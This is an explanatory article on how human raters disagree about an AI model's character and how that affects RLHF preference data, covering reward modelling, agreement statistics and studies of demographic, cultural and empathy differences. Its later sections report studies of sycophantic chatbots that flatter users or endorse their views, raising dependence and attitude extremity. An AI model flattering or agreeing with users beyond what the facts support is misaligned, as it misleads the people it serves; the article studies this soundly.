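# Disagreement among human raters about an AI model's character, and what it does to preference data

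## How human ratings shape a model's character

Companies that build conversational AI models pay people, called raters, to judge the models' replies, then train the models to produce more of what the raters favoured. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), strongly affects a model's character, meaning its lasting manner and dispositions, including how warm, direct and candid it is and how readily it refuses requests. Raters often disagree about these qualities, but developers usually pool their judgments, treating them as if they all came from one person.

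Suppose a user writes that she lost her job this afternoon and asks whether to tell her parents tonight. The model replies, "I'm so sorry. You've handled today with real courage, and whatever you decide will be the right choice." One rater calls the reply warm. Another calls it fawning, because nothing in her message indicated whether she had shown courage. A third calls it evasive, because it doesn't answer her question. All three have read the reply correctly, but each is reacting to a different part of it.

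### Perception and valuation

Raters can disagree about whether a reply is warm, blunt or evasive (perception), or about whether they want a reply like that (valuation). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through followed by rest. Two raters might disagree about whether the first reply is blunt, or they might agree that it is but disagree about whether they want bluntness the night before a talk. A record of which reply each rater chose doesn't show which kind of disagreement they had.

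Studies of chatbots show that people can notice a friendly style without approving of it. *Mind the Style* (2026) reviews research finding that a friendly style tends to make a chatbot seem more socially present, but that people may judge the same style inappropriate when they want to get a task done.

Ordinary trait words hide the difference, because many of them both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such words "thick". *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) lists kind, tactful and boorish among its examples. "Fawning" is another, since a rater who calls a response fawning is both describing how much praise it contains and objecting to that amount.

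Psychologists have a method for separating how a rater describes someone from whether the rater approves. *Gender stereotypes in leadership* uses this method, developed by Peabody, in which raters place a person on two scales, one from extravagant to thrifty and the other from stingy to generous. Thrifty and stingy both describe someone who spends little, while thrifty and generous are both compliments. So a rater who leans towards thrifty and stingy is mostly describing, and a rater who leans towards thrifty and generous is mostly approving. AI replies could be rated in a similar way, instead of on a single "warmth" scale that mixes description with approval. "Warm" and "fawning" would be the favourable and unfavourable words for expressing a lot of sympathy, and "businesslike" and "cold" would be the equivalents for expressing very little.

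The closest measurement of the gap comes from outside AI chat. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed online workers pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and short forum comments. One group said whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers then counted an item as breaking a rule if it had any of the listed features. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each of the four sets had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labelled each item.

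The rules consisted only of the features, so both questions should have produced the same violations. Instead, the factual question produced more in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the people asked the factual question what the judgement was for, such as clothes for an office or school, did not close the gap. For 11 of the 12 features, people asked for a verdict also reported seeing the feature less often. These figures do not carry over to a chatbot's tone, because breaking a dress code is different from annoying a reader. Still, a developer who wants to know which reply is blunter should be wary of inferring it from a question about which reply is better.

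### From a reply to a reward

The usual pipeline starts with a model that can already follow instructions, and, as Lambert sets it out, runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer assembles prompts, which are requests of the kind users send.
2. The model writes two or more candidate replies to each prompt. Developers prefer candidates from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in their habits and the verdicts are most useful when they concern the habits at hand.
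3. A rater compares the candidates or scores them. The resulting records are the preference data.
4. The developer trains a reward model on these data. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number.
5. The language model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model holds the process back, since the reward is only a stand-in for what people want.

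RLHF shapes a model's manner because it grades whole replies by comparing them, whereas earlier training on example answers teaches the model to predict the next fragment of text. These comparisons can pick up qualities that nobody could write down as a rule. However, the preferred reply need not be a good one, since a rater who has to choose between two fawning replies will favor a fawning reply either way.

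Step 4 needs some way of getting from choices to scores. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

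Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the model little. If it scores the chosen reply two points below, the loss is about 2.13 and the change is much larger.

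The score r depends on the prompt and the reply but not on the rater. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single strength, the same for all raters, and treats their choices as noisy reflections of it. If three raters pick the warm reply and a fourth picks the blunt one, the model counts the fourth choice as noise.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the score with the change in a reply's log-probability from that baseline, multiplied by a constant.

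AI models now generate many of the comparisons in preference data, and developers also train character from written descriptions of traits. But Lambert still reports in the November 2026 version of his textbook that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a "competitive moat".

### What raters fill in

The simplest label is a choice between two replies, A and B. Many developers also ask how strongly the rater prefers one. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a rater who found a fawning reply unbearable and one who found it only slightly worse produce the same data point.

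Raters can also score one reply at a time, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or score separate traits. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in a series of public datasets from NVIDIA, about 200 raters in the United States scored replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The list didn't include warmth or candour, so a rater who disliked a reply's tone had no obvious place to record that except the helpfulness score. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons between replies instead.

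Which reply wins can depend on whether raters compare replies side by side or score them one at a time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a case in which raters who compared two replies favoured the denser one and found the other dull. Raters who scored each reply separately penalised the dense one heavily, partly for not following the instructions. The paper attributes such reversals to the rating format. However, different people did the two tasks, with three raters per item, so some of the conflict in any single example may come from differences between the raters.

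The instructions raters receive matter as much as the rating scale. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes a descriptive approach, which invites raters to give their own views, from a prescriptive one, which asks them to apply a single view set out in the guidelines. If the guidelines define "evasive" and two raters still disagree about whether a response is evasive, at least one of them has probably misapplied the definition, or the definition is unclear. If the developer asked for the raters' own opinions, their disagreement is part of the data the developer wanted. Many projects never choose between these approaches, so the level of agreement among their raters has no clear meaning.

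### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items on which raters give the same label, flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 replies as warm or not warm. They both say "warm" for 40 replies and "not warm" for 30. Only Ana says "warm" for 20, and only Ben does for the other 10. Their observed agreement is therefore 70%. Ana says "warm" 60% of the time and Ben 50%, so by chance they would both say "warm" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of replies and "not warm" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *The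 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.6 as the usual bar for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement.

Kappa is unreliable when one label dominates. If Ana and Ben each call 95% of replies polite, they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, and kappa then depends on how much of the remaining 9.5% they also agree on. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checking labels agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI models as safety raters, reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

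For ordered scales there is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these statistics, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement to expect by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Alpha works for any number of raters and tolerates gaps, which is useful when each rater sees only a small part of the data.

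Typical alpha values vary widely with the question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people had coded texts for some concept. Alpha reached 0.869 for negative campaigning, but half of the studies fell below 0.4, with an average of 0.28. None of the studies concerned the manner of an AI model.

A high agreement score may also reflect how the data was processed before the score was calculated. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team collected up to five ratings per reply, kept the three that agreed most, and had human reviewers check every label at least twice. Some of that gain presumably came from catching careless work, but some came from discarding ratings that disagreed with the rest.

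A low agreement score is also hard to interpret. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that neither kappa nor alpha distinguishes systematic bias from random error. An alpha of 0.3 for "warm" could mean that all the raters are partly guessing, or that one group consistently sees warmth where another consistently sees flattery.

### Three assumptions

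Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that developers who train on such labels assume that each rater has a preference about the reply, that the rating task captures that preference, and that merging the labels recovers the right answer when raters disagree. The researchers grant that this is often a fair approximation. When raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them, disagreement is mostly random error, and averaging removes it. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply plausibly fit that description, but judgements of character fit it less well. The researchers give the example of a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive.

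Raters must give an answer whether or not they have a preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that some labels don't reflect one.

Whether the task captures raters' preferences depends partly on its wording. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. In the example of the woman who lost her job, a rater who reads "helpful" as supportive may score the reply highly, and one who reads it as actionable may score it near the bottom, even if both would describe the reply in the same words and would be glad of some sympathy in her place. Asking them again a week later would not expose the problem, because each would give the same answer. The developer should rewrite the question if raters have interpreted it differently, whereas if they want different things, it may make sense to adapt replies to individual users, which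 is called personalisation.

Many tools for cleaning preference data assume that each comparison has one true preference behind it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, describes a method that alternates between estimating that preference from the labels and estimating how often each rater's label matches it. Once the estimates settle, the method gives each rater a reliability score between 0 and 1. This is a sensible way to catch carelessness if the true preference exists. But in a set of comparisons between a warm reply and a blunt one, with no ties allowed, nearly all raters might pick the warm reply. A rater who always picked the blunt one would then score close to 0, while someone who clicked at random would score about 0.5.

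## How different groups rate the same replies

A rater who always picks the blunt reply may be an exception, or may belong to a group in which most people would do the same. If groups differ in their preferences, recruiting more raters from one group changes what the model learns. Researchers can test for such differences by asking people of different backgrounds to rate the same replies. An early example is DICES (2023), a dataset of chatbot conversations in which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues treated disagreement among raters as a signal about safety. More recent studies also cover tone, empathy and trust.

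### Gender, ethnicity and politics

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, surveyed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rated every reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, which gave 27,375 ratings. The five-point scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Raters first saw a definition of each trait. For example, emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions.

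Ali and colleagues report that Black raters gave 44% higher ratings for emotional awareness than White raters, that conservatives gave 27% higher ones than liberals, and that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. According to the paper's supplement, these figures are changes in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If half of White raters agree that a reply is emotionally aware, their odds of agreeing are 1. Black raters' odds are 1.44 times as high, which corresponds to a probability of 1.44 / 2.44, or 59%. The table applies the same calculation to every significant difference in the survey.

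| Trait | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share of the group who agree, if 50% of the comparison group do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional awareness | Black raters | White raters | 1.44 | 59% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black raters | White raters | 1.58 | 61% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 0.82 | 45% |
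| Gender stereotyping | Men | Women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

The odds ratios come from a regression that estimates the effect of one characteristic, such as gender, while holding the others constant. It tested 14 differences for each of the five traits, 70 in all, and these seven passed the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce three or four. The results for Black raters on sensitivity, men on stereotyping and people in their fifties on helpfulness are unlikely to be due to chance. The two results for conservatives are the weakest. A group missing from the table may still differ. Middle Eastern and North African raters had the same odds ratio for emotional awareness as Black raters, but the survey included only 23 of them, so the result wasn't significant.

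The replies were also unlike those of a commercial assistant, since they came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering. All the prompts concerned gender. One asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model accepted the premise. When men and women disagree about how toxic such a reply is, they are disagreeing about an insult to women. They might agree far more about a polite answer to a tax question.

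The researchers also told the model to write some replies as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, and others as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. Conservatives may have found the replies more sensitive because they shared some of the opinions, regardless of the tone. The regression controls for the average effect of each instruction, but not for conservatives and liberals reacting differently to replies written as a Republican voter.

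Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal. For toxicity, the only trait with published figures, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 among both men and women. Two groups' averages can therefore differ even though knowing a rater's group is little help in predicting how that rater will judge a particular reply. Still, when Ali and colleagues trained models on each group's ratings separately, some of the differences carried over into the models' replies.

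### Age

The largest study of group preferences, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), covers more ordinary conversations. The three researchers work for Prolific, a company that finds research participants, and used it to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, including one on communication style, which covered tone and personality, and one on which model was better overall.

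To rank the 28 models, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here η is model A's lead over model B, and a larger ν makes ties more common. The lead combines the difference between the models' general strengths, which is the same for every rater, with the difference between their adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. The standard formula doesn't include these adjustments.

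Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did best with older people.

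These shifts are hard to interpret because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in opinion could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so the groups did not judge identical replies. If older people asked more often about their health, for example, a model that handled medical questions well would rank higher among them even if young and old had the same taste in replies. The study didn't compare men with women.

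Treating the three characteristics separately is also a simplification. Petrova and colleagues checked it by looking at how often people declared ties. Among Americans, the effects of age and politics were roughly additive, and particular combinations of the two accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups. In Britain, combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for 50%. Part of that 50% is probably noise, because some combinations were rare, with only 26 comparisons from Black supporters of Reform UK.

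Ties also indicate which qualities people can tell apart. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. The researchers suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that a chat about cooking or sport gives little evidence either way. On communication style, every age group declared a tie 17% to 20% of the time, so people of all ages usually preferred one model's style to the other's.

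The raters may not have separated a model's manner very sharply from its other qualities. In a pilot study, 514 Americans used six models for everyday tasks and rated them on 30 qualities, including tone, empathy and accuracy. The ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers reduced the list to four broad dimensions. Someone who likes a model overall may rate it higher on both tone and accuracy, so a difference between groups on one quality may reflect how much each group likes the model overall. The main study does show some separation, though, since Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style.

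When all participants see the same replies, differences in topic can't explain why groups rate them differently. For *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues showed 1,485 American adults the same 20 questions and prewritten answers. One question was whether it is safe to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol. Participants believed the answers came from a system that could respond to questions about work, health and general facts. Some only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. The system introduced each answer with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

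The youngest group, Generation Z (aged 18 to 26), was the most sceptical. On a 25-point measure of how human the system seemed, they averaged 1.1 points below the overall mean, while Baby Boomers (58 to 77) averaged 0.5 above it. Generation Z also rated the system as less trustworthy and its answers as less accurate. These results held after the researchers allowed for gender, ethnicity and education. The voice made the system seem more human and more accurate to all generations. Whether the system called itself "I" or "the system" made no difference to how human it seemed.

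Baby Boomers too rated the system's answers as less accurate than average, even though they found it more human than average. Millennials and Generation X rated the answers as more accurate than average, so scepticism didn't simply fall with age. Cohn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which younger people trusted voice assistants more than older people did, and others in which they trusted automation and a customer service chatbot less.

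The study can't separate the effects of being young from those of being born in a particular period, because it surveyed participants only once. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment in May 2024, so the ratings are at least two and a half years old, and members of Generation Z may have changed their minds since. Because the answers they rated were plain statements of fact, the results are better evidence of what each generation thinks of AI than of how it perceives warmth or candour.

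The evidence that demographic groups prefer different models is strongest for age, but later work from Prolific found that demographic categories together explain little of the variation between raters.

### Empathy

Personality may matter as well as demographics. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) reanalysed more than 1,300 comparisons between replies to personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when the user is also short of it. The raters had filled in a questionnaire measuring their cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The researchers split the raters at the median and ranked nine models separately for each half.

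Raters with high empathy ranked Meta's Llama 3 70B in their top two, although it came fifth overall. Raters with low empathy ranked Alibaba's Qwen1.5 110B in their top two. When raters described the replies, they called Llama's emotionally intelligent 82% of the time and Qwen's 58%.

Raters saw Llama as warmer than Qwen, even though Llama used fewer emotional words than any other model. A developer who measured warmth by counting words such as "happy" or "sad" would have ranked the two the other way around. In the sample replies that Wang and colleagues examined, nearly half of Llama's reply acknowledged the user's feelings before giving advice, and it rarely hedged. Qwen's reply moved quickly to suggesting things the user could say.

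Women in the study scored higher than men on both kinds of empathy, which may partly explain any difference in the models they prefer. British and American raters' rankings of Qwen differed by up to seven places, a large gap among nine models, but only 26 raters were American, compared with 181 British. If the Americans did a typical share of the work, each model's American rank rests on about 20 comparisons, too few to be reliable. The researchers suggest that the national gap may be partly due to British raters being more empathetic, but their own table shows that the Americans scored higher on empathy.

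### Culture and language

Much of the research on culture and AI doesn't measure how people read a reply. Some studies record what people in different countries want from AI, as the Community Alignment project did with 15,000 people in five countries. Others look at how people write. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), 86 Japanese participants who wrote emails without AI used more indirect and deferential wording, such as polite request forms and apologies, than 89 Americans did. This doesn't show that Japanese users would find a typical American-style reply abrupt, because people may judge a machine, or a foreigner, by a different standard than their own emails.

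Direct evidence requires both groups to judge the same words. *Perception of Personality and Naturalness through Dialogues by Native Speakers* (Makatchev and Simmons, 2011) reports such evidence from work on robot receptionists for Qatar and the United States. The researchers recruited 166 native speakers of American English and 155 native speakers of Arabic, mostly from Egypt, Morocco and Jordan. Participants read short English dialogues in which a receptionist greeted a visitor, answered a question, disagreed or apologised. The researchers varied how wordy, hedged and formal her lines were, and how closely she echoed the visitor's phrasing. Some participants rated her personality, and others rated how natural she sounded.

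Americans found formal language unnatural in every situation except the apology, while Arabic speakers did not. Arabic speakers took the receptionist's formality as a sign of openness when she disagreed and of conscientiousness when she apologised, but Americans drew neither conclusion. Hedging an apology made her seem more agreeable to Americans but not to Arabic speakers. The researchers found no such contrasts in ratings of extraversion and emotional stability.

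These are differences in perception, since the participants described the receptionist's personality and didn't have to say whether they liked it. They suggest that a model given a single instruction, such as "be formal", could seem to have a different character in different countries. The evidence is old and indirect, though. The researchers asked participants to imagine a woman in her early twenties of their own ethnic background, so the two groups pictured different people, and neither pictured a machine. The study also used only one dialogue for each combination of style and situation, so a single odd phrase could have produced a difference.

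Even native speakers of the same language can read a sentence differently. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) compared British and American readings of words such as "quite" and "very" in three experiments with 49, 39 and 40 people. Participants read, for example, that Amy had told Lisa her baking tips were "very helpful", and judged how helpful Amy had really found them. "Very" strengthened a statement more for British readers than for Americans. British readers took "quite" as weaker than Americans did, mainly in criticism, so "quite boring" seemed milder to them.

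In the second experiment, a narrator described Amy's opinion, so she had no reason to be tactful. The difference over "very" disappeared, but the one over "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" has a partly different literal meaning in the two countries. If the same holds for AI replies, a model that tells a user her opening paragraph is "quite boring" would seem blunter to American readers than to British ones, even if both wanted the same amount of candour.

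Few recent studies have turned up in which people from two cultures rate the same AI replies for politeness or directness, and none that tests honorifics, the forms that mark respect in languages such as Japanese. The closest is a small experiment in *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026). Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers each ranked three AI-written replies in ten situations by how appropriate they were. One reply came from a model with no special instructions, and another came from the same model with a general reminder about relationship, channel and tone. The third came from the researchers' own system, which identifies missing information about the situation and may ask the user one question before writing.

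The two groups chose the same winner in five of the ten situations, where random choices would have matched in three or four. The Chinese raters clearly preferred the researchers' system and ranked the uninstructed model last on average. Among the Japanese raters, the uninstructed model had the best average rank, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The groups disagreed mainly about brevity, boundaries and how much explanation to give. One group had only three people, so this is barely evidence of a national difference. Each group also read the replies in its own language, so the two versions may have differed in politeness.

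The survey by Ali and colleagues was far larger and found no significant difference between American and German raters on any of its five traits. The German raters read machine translations that a native speaker had checked for accuracy. The result is somewhat reassuring for developers who use raters from both countries, but a subtle difference in how Americans and Germans regard directness could easily go unnoticed when many of the replies are crude. Raters from these two countries also can't represent those from Japan or Egypt.

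### Habits of scale use

Groups can also appear to differ because they use rating scales differently. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, some choose them readily, and some tend to agree with any statement they're given. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, average scores will differ even if raters in both perceive the replies the same way.

Suppose two groups rate the warmth of a cold, a neutral and a warm reply from 1 to 7. The first group gives them 1, 4 and 7. The second avoids extremes and gives them 3, 4 and 5. Both groups put the replies in the same order, and the second group rates the cold reply higher than the first group does. A developer who compared only the scores for the warm reply would miss this and conclude that the second group saw less warmth in it.

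One remedy is to standardise each rater's scores:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

In the example, both groups have a mean of 4, and their standard deviations are 3 and 1. Standardising therefore turns both groups' ratings into −1, 0 and 1, and the apparent difference disappears. Machino and colleagues standardised their participants' answers this way before comparing the two countries.

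Makatchev and Simmons compared how each group ranked the styles, rather than the raw scores, and whether a score was clearly above or below 4, the midpoint of their seven-point scale. A habit of avoiding extreme scores affects neither comparison, but a habit of agreeing could still push a score over the midpoint.

Both remedies can remove real differences along with false ones. If the cautious group really saw little contrast between the cold reply and the warm one, standardising would hide that. Subtracting each rater's mean also hides any tendency to find all the replies colder than other people do. Generation Z's low scores, for example, could reflect real scepticism or a habit of marking low. Standardising all their answers together would remove most of the difference in either case, so a developer couldn't tell from the result which explanation was right.

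Comparing ratings across several traits can sometimes show whether groups judge replies differently or just use the rating scale differently. In the survey by Ali and colleagues, Black raters agreed more often than White raters that replies were emotionally aware and sensitive. If they simply tended to agree with statements, they should also have agreed more often that replies were toxic or stereotyped. If they were simply generous, they should have found the replies less toxic. But their odds ratios for toxicity and stereotyping were almost exactly 1. Men differed from women on toxicity and stereotyping but not on the three favourable traits. General habits of scale use therefore explain both results poorly.

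Comparisons between two replies avoid much of the problem, because a rater can choose A over B without deciding what counts as a 5. Some people may still declare ties more freely than others. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, ties for the overall winner rose from 9.7% among the youngest group to 12.5% among the oldest. If older raters generally favored the middle option, ties should have risen on every question, but they stayed about level for communication style. Comparisons also don't show how raters would score each reply on its own. If one group finds both replies cold and another finds both warm, they may still choose the same winner, and the developer will record agreement.

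## How expectations and prior opinions change what a reply seems to be

Two people of the same age, nationality and politics can read the same reply differently because they bring different beliefs to it. For example, only one of them may already agree with what the reply says, or suspect that chatbots flatter people to keep them talking. Such beliefs can affect whether the reply seems warm or fawning, honest or biased, and careful or evasive.

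### Warm or fawning

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems, meaning how far it flatters or agrees with users beyond what the facts or their interests support. They tested it on 877 people in three samples. Each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then said how far they agreed with a series of statements about the chatbot. The final version has eight statements, which fall into three facets:

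- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, and didn't dispute the user's points or question the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered the user excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

People who saw one facet in a chatbot tended to see the others too, but the facets correlated with different overall impressions. The table shows the correlations in the second and third samples. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

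| Impression of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Intention to use | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic overall also seemed more empathetic (0.32 and 0.24). That link came from agreement and excitement. Perceived obsequiousness had almost no relationship with perceived empathy, though people who thought a chatbot was fawning trusted it less. A rater can therefore sincerely call the same reply both warm and fawning.

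Some of the distrust may come from the questionnaire's wording, since "excessive flattery", like "fawning", already expresses disapproval. Also, each participant read only one of sixteen conversations, so the correlations reflect differences between conversations as well as between readers.

Readers did vary, though. In the second sample, half the conversations came from a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter. Its average score for obsequiousness was 3.8 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so a fair number of people probably rated it near the middle of the scale. AI models made much sharper distinctions when they applied the same statements to 838 conversations. People rated the flattering chatbot only 0.4 points higher on excitement than its more critical counterpart, while the three models rated it about 2 points higher. A developer who used these models in place of human readers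 would conclude that enthusiasm is a strong sign of sycophancy, even though people saw little connection between the two.

Outside the laboratory, users differ on whether a model's agreement is a fault. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They estimated roughly, using lists of emotional words, that 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9% was negative. Some users described ChatGPT's agreement as friendliness or emotional support. One, who worked in mental health, praised it for telling people that seeking help had taken immense courage, which is close to what the model in the opening example told the woman who had lost her job. Another was sick of being complimented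 on every question and wanted a direct answer.

These users were discussing different replies, so the study can't show two people reading the same words differently, but it does suggest which beliefs matter. Several users had tested ChatGPT by giving it weak ideas, and found that it praised those as well. Praise is only informative if a worse idea would have received less of it, and a rater who sees a single reply can't tell whether it would have. That rater may call a reply warm when an experienced user would call it fawning. Another user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT was so encouraging, but lost all motivation after coming to see the same praise as deliberate people-pleasing.

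People can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer, even when they knew the praise was insincere or inaccurate.

A developer could try to settle the matter by defining sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply moves towards it, and the move makes the reply less truthful, less critical or less complete. Warmth alone doesn't count. Raters could still disagree about the opening example under this definition. The woman never claimed to have been brave, so the model had no such claim to echo, but a rater might think her message implied a wish for reassurance.

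### Honest or biased

People tend to think a chatbot is more honest when it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated its integrity ("moral trust") 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale. Across the paper's experiments, participants often called the agreeing chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest".

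In another of these experiments, participants read a single reply to an imagined conflict. Agreement raised moral trust less when the reply also had a warm, human-like style. The result was barely statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people become a little suspicious when a chatbot is both agreeable and very friendly.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in political conversations. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, one chatbot in the first experiment, on gun control, had to affirm whatever the participant thought, so it was biased by design. The other had to question the participant's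 beliefs and introduce other perspectives. In the third experiment, the researchers separated validation from facts. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot mainly because it validated them, but their attitudes became more extreme because of the one-sided facts.

The agreeing and disagreeing chatbots wrote different things, which may explain part of the gap in perceived bias. A chatbot told to challenge people might seem pushy to anyone. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) dealt with this problem by choosing the chatbot's opinion at random. They had 1,000 people in Britain discuss one of five topics, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment, with a version of GPT-5 that argued either for or against. The chatbot therefore argued each position to both supporters and opponents.

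On average, participants rated the chatbot about equally warm whichever of the two positions it took (3.20 and 3.27 out of 5). But the more a participant had agreed with its position beforehand, the warmer, more competent and more trustworthy they found the chatbot. Prior agreement had a correlation of 0.26 with warmth, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in warmth ratings.

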